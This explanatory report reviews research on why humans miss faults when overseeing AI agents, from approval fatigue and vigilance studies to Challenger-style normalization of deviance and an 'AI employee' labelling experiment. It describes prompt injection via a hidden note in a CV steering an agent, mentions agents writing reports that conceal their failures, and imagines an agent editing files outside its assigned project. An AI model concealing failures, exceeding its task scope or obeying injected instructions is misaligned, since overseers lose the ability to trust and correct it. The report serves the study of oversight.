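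Programmers showed a similar weakness when they judged assertions, which are lines of code that specify what must be true at some point in a program. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers on assertions written by AI. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Plain-language explanations did not help overall. Reviewing an agent's pull request calls for the same kind of judgement, although these programmers were not supervising an agent.

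In all these studies, people knew their job was to judge the AI's work. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people instead did ordinary tasks, such as choosing the best job candidate, with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. A hidden note in a CV, for instance, could steer the agent's recommendation. Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Among people who had seen only a general warning at the start, fewer than one in ten had noticed something. Stronger warnings raised this to between a fifth and a quarter. Technical experts did no better than other people.

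These rates measure what people noticed without being asked to look, so they are not directly comparable with the share of bad prompts that a reviewer refuses. They may better reflect everyday work, where people delegate a task to get the result rather than to inspect the agent.

By contrast, one experiment, *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), found that people avoided most manipulative website designs more often when supervising an agent than when working alone. The 22 participants did half of the tasks themselves and supervised recordings of OpenAI's web agent Operator for the other half. Of the 16 designs, such as a box already ticked to share their data, they avoided 10 more often when supervising, four equally often and two less often. But they reported noticing fewer of the manipulations when supervising, and several said they had looked only at whatever the agent selected.

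This is partly because people stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, even if they hadn't spotted the trick. The researchers had also picked the agent that was best at avoiding these designs on its own. A person and a good agent can therefore do better together than the person would alone, even if supervising makes the person less observant.

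### Do reviewers miss more over time?

Several independent teams have found low catch rates, with different people, agents and kinds of error. There is much less evidence that catch rates fall as people get used to an agent.

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, whose testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people and don't show how one person's attention changes during a session.

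The comparison would still be fair if the company had placed the command at random and every session had been long enough to include a late one. The company doesn't explain in its article how it chose the position. Testers who clicked through prompts without reading them would probably have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner, and would have been likely to miss a dangerous command at any point. If the late group contained more of these testers, its catch rate would be lower even if nobody's attention had declined.

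The article doesn't give the size of the groups either, but the overall rate of 13.6% limits how large the late group could have been. If testers in the middle of a session caught between 5% and 17%, the late group had at most about 300 people. Even if it had only 100, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the gap. The main doubt is whether the early and late testers were alike.

Dissanayake and colleagues saw the opposite trend. Participants fixed 27.8% of silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 51.4% in the second. Between the rounds, they saw the results of their first three solutions. One participant recalled that, after learning a solution had failed, they thought "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly from then on.

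Practice could also explain the improvement. By the second round, participants had used the interface for three tasks and knew better what the requirements were like. Everyone saw their results, so no group had practice without feedback. Participants did some extra checking in about 92% of attempts in both rounds, but they recognised the defect in 54% of attempts in the second round, up from 31% in the first. Either feedback or practice could have improved their checks. Their confidence hardly changed, which suggests that seeing their results had not made them much more doubtful about their own work.

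The experiment also hints that attention might fade quickly after a visible failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one task with correct code came in between. Perhaps the failure made people suspicious and a single success was enough to reassure them. In the researchers' earlier interviews, one person said that an AI's citation of a non-existent article "snapped me out of it".

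But the 24 tasks came from 12 people and the 11 tasks from only six. Each participant went through the three conditions in the same order in both rounds, so the six may have been worse at finding defects. Two more fixes would have raised their rate to 27%. The researchers call the result suggestive. They calculate that chance alone would produce a gap this large a little under 5% of the time, which is weak evidence when a study makes this many comparisons. Overall, participants fixed about 40% of silent defects, whether the defects came before or after the visible failure in a round.

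If months of using agents made people less attentive, those with more experience of agents should have missed more. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between experience with agents and success, but with 36 people they could have detected only a fairly strong link. Experience might also teach people where agents go wrong while making them less inclined to look, and these two effects could cancel out.

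The other experiments were too short to show much of a decline. Participants answered at most 18 prompts in Yan's experiment, and 12 after two practice trials in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, so many of their misses must have had a cause other than long exposure.

Some arguments about approval fatigue assume that reviewers' attention declines. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five requests a day with one that sends 500, and concludes that asking a person about more actions can make oversight less safe. This follows if each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, as Turan's model assumes. Turan calls fatigue obvious, but notes that the results come from modelling and not from studies of people. None of these experiments measured how fast attention runs out or whether it recovers overnight, which researchers would need to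 know to work out how many requests are too many.

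## Why does a person's attention to a reliable machine fade?

Tiredness is only one of several reasons people miss faults in a machine that usually works. They may lose focus within half an hour, turn to other work, believe the machine's account of what it did, or stop noticing a prompt that always looks the same. They may also look closely and still miss the fault because they have lost the skill to recognise it. Most of the evidence comes from radar, flight simulators and X-ray searches, so it is better evidence of what could go wrong with agents than of how often it does.

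### Watching for something rare

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The longer they watched their screens, the more blips they missed, even though they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. Mackworth's investigation began systematic laboratory research on vigilance, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the National Academies Press.

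Mackworth had people watch a clock-like device whose hand moved in steps. They had to spot an occasional double step, as Noyes explains. According to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock*, there were about 12 double steps per half-hour, and sessions usually lasted two hours. At one step per second, about one movement in 150 was a double step.

Detection fell by about 10% in the first half-hour, then more slowly for the rest of the watch. Researchers have since found this pattern, called the vigilance decrement, in many other tasks. At least half of the loss usually comes in the first 15 minutes.

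Psychologists still disagree about what exactly declines. Since the 1960s they have tried to find out with signal detection theory, which combines the catch rate and the false alarm rate into two new quantities:

sensitivity = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. If sensitivity falls, the person has become worse at telling bad actions from harmless ones. If the criterion rises, she needs stronger evidence before she objects, so she stops fewer actions, both bad and harmless.

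In many vigilance studies, people's criterion for reporting a signal rises, perhaps because they learn how rare signals are, while their sensitivity holds steady. The National Academies chapter finds real losses of sensitivity mainly in demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or rapid events. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, adds a third possibility, that people sometimes stop looking. Someone who is daydreaming reports neither real signals nor false alarms, which is hard to distinguish in the data from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

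A long run of permission prompts with a rare bad one has the same structure as the clock test. In vigilance experiments, people miss more of the signals and their performance declines more steeply when events come faster, even if the share of events that are signals stays the same. An agent that asks for permission ten times a minute should therefore be harder to supervise than one that asks every few minutes, even if 1% of the requests are bad in both cases.

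But a double step is over in a moment, whereas a permission prompt usually stays on the screen until someone answers it. Watching a clock hand is also much simpler than reading code. When researchers gave people complex displays with between 6 and 36 sources to monitor, people missed signals throughout, but detection hardly declined over several hours. Another experiment, with three displays, found a decline almost from the start, and nobody has fully reconciled these results. The vigilance decrement therefore explains careless clicking through simple prompts better than it explains a poor review of a long diff.

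### A reliable machine and a second task

Unlike the clock watchers, the participants in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) had other tasks to do. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the participants were responsible for catching those.

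The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching what it missed. This group included people whose routine was always poor, which suggests that predictability mattered as well as quality.

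When monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. Complacency therefore differs from the vigilance decrement, which appears even when a person has nothing else to do.

Delegating work to an agent creates the conditions for complacency, because people delegate partly so that they can do something else in the meantime. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one person described scrolling through YouTube while OpenAI's coding agent Codex worked. Another would give an agent a prompt, do something else and come back only to inspect what it had built.

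The comparison with a cockpit works best when the agent runs without permission prompts. A pilot has to keep flying while a gauge goes wrong, but a developer can finish her email before she answers a prompt. Under auto-approve, the agent doesn't wait for her, so she has to notice a problem while doing other work.

The simulator's routine also did only one job, while an agent does several and may be excellent at fixing tests but poor at judging which files matter. A developer who has watched it fix tests for a month may expect it to be just as reliable when it starts deleting files. Critics of the idea of complacency argue that watching a reliable agent less can be sensible.

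### Believing the machine's account

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias are two forms of the same attention problem. A complacent person doesn't look at the evidence of a fault. A person with automation bias may see the evidence but give it too little thought, because the machine has already supplied an answer. She may then fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, or follow its wrong advice.

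Their review found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not remove complacency, and training or instructions did not prevent automation bias. If they are right, telling a developer to be careful won't help much unless it also changes what she looks at.

A fluent summary is the most likely reason a person's attention to an agent fades. When an agent finishes a task, it usually describes what it did in clear, confident prose. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points to studies in which people took a chatbot's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. It also notes that agents sometimes write reports that conceal their failures.

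A pilot who doubts a warning can often check it against an independent instrument. A developer may not have an independent source, because the agent can write the code, the tests and the summary. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment asked the agent to generate tests and then ran them. This can be a good check, but only if the person understands what the tests cover. An agent that misread a requirement when writing the code may misread it again when writing the tests.

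The developer is also better off than the pilot because the evidence is in the diff, if she takes the time to read it. A cockpit alarm rarely comes with such a complete record.

### Rare faults and hasty answers

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for targets in images somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The researchers suggested that people who keep correctly answering "no target" start to give up the search sooner.

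The total number of misses still falls when targets are rare. In 1,000 images, a reviewer who misses 7% of 500 targets misses 35, while one who misses 30% of 10 targets misses three. A better agent can lower its reviewer's catch rate and still cause less damage overall.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that people often saw the target but pressed the wrong key out of habit. They asked 20 young adults to search 1,400 times each for a tool among pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Half of the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

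| Share of searches with a tool | Missed, no correction allowed | Missed, correction allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

With the correction key, people no longer missed significantly more tools when tools were rare. They used the key almost entirely to fix misses, and because they got no feedback, they must have noticed the mistakes themselves. People in the other group answered about a quarter of a second faster just before they missed a tool than just before they found one.

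Haste is probably not the whole explanation. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven changes that Wolfe's team later tried, and forcing people to answer more slowly was among those that didn't help. Fleck and Mitroff reply that the delay may have been too short to overcome the habit of answering "no", or that people may have started searching later.

In the group without a correction key, people caught 90% of the tools at 50% prevalence, with a false alarm rate of 0.70%. At 2% prevalence, they caught 69%, with a false alarm rate of 0.06%. In signal detection terms, sensitivity was almost the same (3.74 at 50% prevalence and 3.73 at 2%), but the criterion rose from 0.59 to 1.37. This is a rough calculation from the published group averages, but it suggests that people could tell a tool from a toy as well as before and had become more reluctant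 to say "yes".

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) found the same in a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people's criterion much stricter but had no reliable effect on sensitivity. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, so the published average may be too high. The shift was larger when people learned after every search whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept reminding them that "no" was the correct answer.

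People who review an agent's actions rarely get such explicit feedback, but approving a command that then runs without trouble may have a similar effect. If so, each harmless approval would make the reviewer a little less willing to refuse the next request.

People's minds may also wander more when there is little to find. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 60 people who searched for a letter T among Ls. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had just been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering explained missed Ts better than their rarity did. But they relied on people's own reports and did not control whose minds wandered. They still think rarity has some direct effect.

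Experience offers little protection against missing rare targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which trained radiologists and airport security staff also missed rare targets more often than common ones. The effect gets worse when targets are extremely rare. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, used data from a game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. Players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

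People also miss a rare target more often than a common one when they search for both in the same session. As *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* points out, low vigilance or a habit of giving up early should affect both kinds equally, so neither can explain the difference. A developer who regularly rejects edits over style may still miss a destructive command, because she sees so few of them.

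How well this research applies to agents depends on the type of review. Fleck and Mitroff warn that their participants took under three seconds per search, while radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and read fewer than 100 a day. Hasty key presses are therefore unlikely to explain radiologists' misses. Baggage screeners take three to five seconds per bag. Approving a prompt took about eight seconds in Yan's experiment, which is closer to screening bags, while reviewing a pull request is closer to reading X-rays.

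Searchers in these experiments also knew what a tool looks like, but a developer asked to approve a command to delete "old_exports" can't tell from the prompt whether it is bad, because that depends on what the directory holds. And a correction key only helps if the mistake can still be undone. She may realise her error half a second after clicking "approve", but by then the agent may have deleted the files.

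### The same box again

Permission prompts also tend to look alike. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2015) put people in a brain scanner and repeatedly showed them the same security warnings, such as those a browser shows before it opens a suspicious website. Activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply at the second showing and kept falling with further ones.

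Part of this drop may be harmless, because the brain needs less effort to recognise a picture it has already seen. Some of the same researchers then tested whether the drop affects behaviour. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance and colleagues first recorded people's brain activity and eye movements over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings declined over the week but recovered at least partly overnight.

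They also ran a three-week field experiment in which people installed apps on their own phones and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. People heeded the warnings much less over time. The decline was much smaller for people whose warnings kept changing in appearance, which is good evidence that seeing the same design repeatedly was part of the cause.

App permissions are probably the closest match to agent prompts in this older research, since in both cases a person must allow something before it happens. But an agent's prompt contains a different command each time, even if the box around it stays the same. The experiments don't show whether someone who has stopped noticing the box also stops reading the command inside it. A developer might ignore the familiar layout because she has learned where the important line is.

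A security warning is usually meant to make a person stop, so someone who ignores it is often making a mistake. But an agent's request is nearly always harmless, so a developer who approves it without looking is usually making the right choice, and she gets few signs that she has stopped paying attention.

### Losing the skill to check

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a different problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they think a machine will do it better than a person, then ask a person to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But the person's skills deteriorate because the machine now does the routine work that kept them in practice. Taking over also requires more skill than usual, because something has gone wrong.

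Bainbridge thought that the first generation of operators would cope better than later ones because they had learned the job by hand before automation. She concluded that operators of the most successful systems may need the most training, since they so rarely have to step in.

The best-known recent evidence with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after they introduced AI to highlight possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the introduction, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

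A drop of this size is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study was not a randomised experiment. The patients before and after were different people, and other changes at the centres could have contributed. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, so they may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to point things out, and searched less actively when it was off. They might recover from that habit faster than from a loss of skill.

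The evidence is thinner for software. In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI erodes the abilities that oversight requires. They cite studies of weaker critical thinking and vigilance among people who use AI a lot, but much of the research they cite concerns chatbots or older kinds of automation. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". In that team's experiment, better programmers fixed more silent defects, so programmers who lose skill would plausibly catch fewer of them.

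Mitchell and colleagues also worry about people who never learn the skill. A junior developer who has used agents from her first day may have written too little code by hand to recognise a subtle mistake. She has no skill to lose in the way Bainbridge described, so a study that compares people with their earlier selves would not detect the problem.

Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, where an operator may have minutes to take control of a failing process. A developer can usually stop the agent, ask a colleague and return to the problem the next day. The developer doesn't need to be fast, but needs the skill far more often than the operator does, because every review requires it, not only emergencies.

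### Telling the mechanisms apart

Several of these mechanisms can operate at once, and a missed command looks the same in a log whatever the cause. But each leads to different predictions about when misses should rise and what should reduce them. The predictions below apply the older findings to agents, and hardly anyone has tested them there.

| Mechanism | Misses should rise with | Misses should fall after |
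|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Time spent watching, even with no other work | A break or an interruption |
| Complacency | A second task, if the agent performs steadily | Dropping the second task |
| Automation bias | A convincing but wrong summary | Removing the summary |
| Rare-target effect | Fewer bad requests of that kind | More bad requests of that kind |
| Habituation | Repetition of prompts that look the same | A change in appearance, or partly after a night's rest |
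| Skill loss | Months of delegating the work | Practice without the agent |

Anthropic found that the catch rate fell within sessions, which fits at least three of these explanations. The testers could have lost focus, got used to the prompt, or learned to expect harmless commands. To separate the first two, the company could give some testers a short break before the dangerous command and show others a redesigned prompt without a break. This would not separate them completely, because an unfamiliar prompt might also work as an interruption, like the telephone call that Mackworth found could restore detection.

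The vigilance decrement is a poor explanation for changes over months. People recover from it after a rest, and most of the GitHub reviewers Yu and colleagues studied had plenty of time between reviews. If they really were checking less, complacency, habituation or skill loss are more plausible causes.

The false alarm rate would also help show whether someone has become more reluctant to object or has lost skill. If she is more reluctant, she should refuse fewer harmless actions as well as fewer bad ones. If she has lost skill, she should confuse the two more often, so she may catch fewer bad actions while refusing as many harmless ones as before, or more. Without a false alarm rate, we can't tell from Anthropic's results which explanation is right.

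## How does a whole organisation come to accept less checking?

An organisation can come to accept less checking even when none of its employees is tired or distracted. The best-known explanation is the normalization of deviance, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Staff notice something worrying, find reasons to consider it harmless, and get used to it when nothing bad follows. Writers on AI now apply the term to companies that supervise agents loosely, but the comparison is only partly right. NASA's engineers had a detailed standard and kept examining the evidence of damage, whereas many companies have no clear rules for agents, and some may never look at what the agents did.

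### What happened before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The rubber-like O-rings in one joint of a booster rocket had failed to seal it, and hot gas burned through the booster's wall. For years, engineers had been finding damaged O-rings after shuttle flights.

Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), asks why NASA kept flying. Engineers and managers went through the same steps again and again:

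1. After a flight, engineers found O-ring damage that they had not expected from the design.
2. They analysed it and concluded that it did not threaten the next flight, because they had fixed the cause or because the damage seemed to stay within safe limits.
3. This conclusion set a new baseline. Engineers now expected some damage and worried only about damage beyond that level.
4. The next shuttle returned safely, which seemed to confirm the analysis. When more damage appeared, they judged it against the new baseline.

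The warning signs were also hard to read at the time, as Vaughan explains in *System Effects*. When a flight with little or no damage followed one with a damaged ring, engineers thought they had solved the problem. Some damage went beyond the accepted range, but in circumstances so unusual that they didn't expect it to happen again. Engineers came to see recurring damage as a sign that the machine was working as predicted. Many other parts of the shuttle also had problems on every mission, so one more fault caused little alarm.

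NASA did stop flights to fix problems that looked urgent, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine. But it had to keep to its launch schedule to secure its yearly funding from Congress, and it did not stop for a thorough study of a fault that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

This continued without anyone hiding the problem. Before each launch, the engineers' risk assessments went through a four-level review that was formal, adversarial and open to everyone. But the senior reviewers depended on the project teams for information, so they ended up confirming the teams' conclusions. NASA's own safety staff could not run independent tests, and an outside safety panel inspected only occasionally. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that an organisation's structure obscures how serious a problem is from those responsible for oversight. A manager who knows only that someone approved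 each of an agent's actions is in a similar position.

The pattern recurred at NASA. Foam debris had struck shuttles for years before a piece fatally damaged Columbia in 2003. A few days after the accident, the shuttle programme manager said of the foam, "We were comfortable with it." The official investigation found few differences between the organisational causes of the two accidents. This supports Vaughan's account, but it is not an independent test, because Vaughan worked on the investigation's staff and the investigators compared their evidence with her earlier findings. Both analyses also started from a disaster and looked back for its causes. Organisations accept small anomalies all the time, and two accidents at one agency can't show how often this leads to disaster.

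### The engineers followed the rules

People often use the term in a simpler sense. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) describes deviance as "ignoring safety protocols or otherwise relaxing their standards". Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* also describes it as a departure from safety protocols.

Vaughan started out with a similar view. She had chosen Challenger as an example of misconduct because the presidential commission that investigated the accident reported that NASA managers had broken rules. Vaughan (2004) recalls in *Theorizing disaster* that 13 months into the project she examined three of the most controversial violations in detail and found that the managers had complied fully with NASA's rules. For example, commission members thought that managers had waived requirements recklessly, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger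 Launch Decision*, but the waivers were a formal NASA procedure. Vaughan concluded that the accident resulted from a mistake, not misconduct.

The deviation was first of all in the hardware, which did not perform as its designers had expected. The decisions to keep flying were normal to the people who made them, and looked deviant only to outsiders after the accident. Following the rules made the decision-makers more confident, because they believed they had done everything possible to make the flight safe. The day before the launch, engineers at a contractor objected that the cold might affect the O-rings, but they didn't have enough data to persuade the managers.

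A company that uses agents can therefore comply perfectly with its rules while its standards slip. Suppose the insurance company requires a person to approve every change an agent makes, and everyone complies. A reviewer notices that the agent has edited a file outside the project she gave it. She checks the edit, finds it harmless, and writes in the team's notes that the agent sometimes tidies neighbouring files. Her colleagues read the note and stop questioning such edits. Months later the agent changes the file that sets the limits on claims, and a reviewer approves the change without breaking any rule, because edits outside the project are now normal.

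### Unused rules and costly checks

Practical drift better explains why some companies do stop following their own rules. The idea comes from Scott Snook, a US Army officer who studied how American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Snook describes how each unit had gradually adapted the written procedures to its own daily work. The changes made sense for each unit and caused no trouble while the units worked separately, but they became dangerous when the units had to coordinate, because each assumed the others still followed the written procedures.

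The people who run agents and the people who review the results could each check less because they rely on the other to do it. A developer may stop reading her agent's code because company rules require a colleague to review every pull request. The colleague may skim it because he assumes that she has read it. Either shortcut might be fairly safe if the other person still followed the rules.

Vaughan's process begins with a warning sign that people explain away. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described in 1997 how safety can erode without any such sign. Managers push for lower costs, and staff look for ways to reduce their workload. People feel both pressures every day, but they often can't see the limit of safe working until they cross it. Working practices therefore tend to move towards that limit.

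Suppose a thorough review of an agent's work costs the company $50 in staff time and prevents $200 of damage on average. The company should want the review, but if the reviewer's manager judges her by the number of tasks she finishes, she has a reason to skip it, because it takes her half an hour and gains her almost nothing. *Delegation and Verification under AI* makes a similar argument with a mathematical model, in which some workers check less than their institution would want even though they are rational and the AI has improved. In the model, tiny differences in people's ability to verify the AI's work can lead to very different behaviour. A company could therefore find that some staff check carefully and others hardly at all, even if they are all equally conscientious.

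### Does the idea fit AI agents?

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in a 2025 essay, which Willison quotes. Rehberger argues that companies treat the output of language models as reliable and safe, although the models don't follow instructions consistently. He is particularly worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page. More and more systems let models act on such material. Usually nothing goes wrong, and companies relax or drop human oversight because "it worked last time". He says they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

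A clean record is indeed weaker evidence than it may seem. Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If every flight had carried a 5% risk of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would still have happened about 29% of the time:

(1 − 0.05)^24 ≈ 0.29

Similarly, if an agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of doing serious damage each time it runs, there is a 37% chance that it will do none in its first 1,000 runs. Both calculations assume that each attempt carries the same risk, which isn't true of prompt injection. An attacker may not have tried yet, or may wait until the agent has access to something valuable. Even a long record without an attack is therefore little evidence of what would happen during one.

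Rehberger is right about this error in reasoning, but it is less clear that the error amounts to the normalization of deviance, partly because many companies may never have had a standard to depart from. According to BSI (2026), a standards organisation, only 24% of business leaders in its 2025 research reported having an AI governance programme, and 47% said that formal processes control the use of AI. These figures cover AI in general, and BSI has a commercial interest in companies adopting standards. Still, they suggest that many firms never had a rule about checking agents.

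Older rules may still apply, however. Many software companies required a second person to review every change to important code long before they had agents. A company that exempts agents from that rule because their early changes went well is departing from its own standard, even if it has no AI policy.

An open decision to check less is not necessarily a sound one. Anthropic announced its switch to auto mode, gave reasons and published a catch rate for the automated reviewer. NASA also made formal decisions, supported by an engineering analysis, to accept O-ring damage. The analysis has to cover the conditions in which the system could fail, and NASA's did not deal adequately with the cold.

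People at NASA repeatedly saw warning signs and reinterpreted them. Rehberger mostly describes a different problem, in which companies are reassured because nothing has happened. A developer who approves an agent's actions without reading them sees no anomalies to explain away. Her company could understand its risks less well than NASA did, since NASA knew about the damage.

Prompt injection is a closer match. Security specialists know about the weakness, and Willison worries that nobody will care about it until it causes real economic harm. A company that reads about such an attack and decides its own agents are unlikely to encounter one is acting somewhat like NASA's engineers, who discounted damage that seemed to come from unusual circumstances. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who knew of an incident or a worrying practice were more likely to approve actions without close review.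 This is consistent with the comparison, but the survey doesn't show how those developers interpreted what they knew, or whether they knew it before they got used to approving actions this way.

### Can it happen in months?

Vaughan reconstructed the decisions NASA made about the boosters from 1977 to 1985. Office workers have had capable agents for far less time. Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse* notes that ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and that agents could complete multi-step tasks by 2025. The consultancy suggests that people came to see agents as workers before companies had built ways to oversee them.

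The GitHub reviews and the Claude Code settings suggest that individual habits can change within months, but they cover only what individuals do. To show that a company's standards had changed, researchers would need to track what its policies required, what managers tolerated and how staff explained each exception. None of the usage records contains this information.

A fast change may be more dangerous than a slow one. Vaughan points out that a long build-up gives people more opportunities to intervene. Vendors also update agents every few months, so a company may rely on experience with a version it no longer uses. On the other hand, employees who remember the stricter practice are more likely to still work there after six months than after nine years, and they can object. Agents also produce evidence much faster than shuttles did. A company could learn from 1,000 agent runs in a week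 if someone examined them, whereas NASA had only 24 flights to learn from before Challenger.

### Calling the agent an employee

Some companies now give AI agents a name, a job title and a place on the organisation chart. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested whether this affects how well managers check the agents' work. Of the 1,261 human resources and finance managers they surveyed, 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts.

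About a week later, 857 of the managers took part in an experiment. They had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budget documents that contained planted errors. Managers in the same field got the same documents, but the researchers told each manager, at random, that the drafter was an AI tool, an "AI employee" called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex. The analysis covers the 813 managers who passed an attention check, of whom 713 submitted reviewed documents.

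On average, calling the AI an employee rather than a tool made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. Managers who thought an AI tool had written the documents caught 41% of the errors, and the "employee" label changed this by less than half a percentage point. Given the sample size, the true average effect is unlikely to be more than about four percentage points in either direction.

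The results were different among managers whose organisations already listed agents on their charts. The table shows the results with the "AI tool" label and the percentage-point change when the label was "AI employee".

| | No agents on chart: AI tool | Change with AI employee | Agents on chart: AI tool | Change with AI employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 42% | +1.5 | 37% | −7.1 |
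| Asked for further review | 45% | −3.1 | 50% | +22.1 |
| Responsibility assigned to self | 62% | +0.5 | 51% | −9.3 |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 12% | +1.7 | 19% | +8.4 |

The researchers' headline figure is a 16% fall in error detection. It refers to the F1 score, which combines the catch rate with precision, the share of a manager's flags that marked real errors:

F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate ÷ (precision + catch rate)

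This score fell by 0.069 from 0.44, a relative drop of about 16%. The catch rate alone fell by 7.1 percentage points from 37%, a relative drop of about 19%. The share of managers who requested further review rose from 50% to about 72%, a relative increase of 44%.

Calling the AI an employee had no clear effect on how confident the managers were in signing off the documents, so greater trust does not seem to explain why they checked less. The word "employee" alone doesn't explain it either, because the same group of managers showed no comparable drop in checking when they believed a human employee had written the documents. They may instead have felt less responsible. One manager told the researchers that when an AI makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". Krass says in *Adding AI to the Org Chart* that people at another firm, which had named its agent Kevin,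 would ask why Kevin had made a mistake. But a company can't discipline Kevin or hold it liable, so a person still has to answer for the error.

### A strong result in a small group

The comparison of labels within this group is still randomised, but it includes few people. If 23% of the final sample worked at such organisations, the group had about 190 managers, or roughly 60 for each label. Researchers who look at enough subgroups will find some large differences by chance. If the effect on F1 were really the same in both kinds of organisation, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, which is not strong evidence when a study has several outcomes. The evidence is better for requests for further review, where the figure is about 0.4%.

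It is also unclear whether the researchers planned this comparison before they saw the data. Bedard (2026) registered the experiment in advance, in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, but the public entry doesn't mention organisation charts, and the detailed analysis plan is not public. The entry schedules the experiment for 9 to 16 January 2026, while the researchers' March draft dates it to January 2025, apparently by mistake.

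Even if the difference is real, the chart may not be its cause. Companies chose for themselves whether to list agents on their charts. Those that did were larger and more often in technology or finance, and their managers were less senior and used AI more. Wiles and colleagues tested company size, the technology industry and daily AI use, and found that none produced the same pattern. Other differences could still matter. For example, these companies may already send AI-written work to a second reviewer, so their managers would be used to asking for one.

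The descriptions also differed in how long the AI had been in use. Managers in the tool group read that they had "recently started using" the tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. People might reasonably check an assistant less closely after working with it for half a year. This difference can't explain why only one group of managers reacted, but it means the experiment did not isolate the effect of the word "employee".

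Many public accounts leave out that the effect appeared only in a subgroup. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, which summarises a Harvard Business Review article by members of the team, reports that managers "identified 18% fewer errors" in a study of more than 1,200 managers. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, also presents the drop as the general result. The 18% figure isn't in the March draft, but it is close to the 19% fall in the catch rate, so the article may use that measure instead of F1. The July 2026 version of the paper still gives about 16% for the subgroup, according to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*.

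Wiles told HCAMag that managers were "kicking it down the road" when they asked for further review, but many of the extra requests seem to have come from managers who did need a second reviewer. The experiment rewarded managers for asking for help if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and penalised them if they had caught more. In the organisations with agents on their charts, the AI employee label made managers' choices match their performance better.

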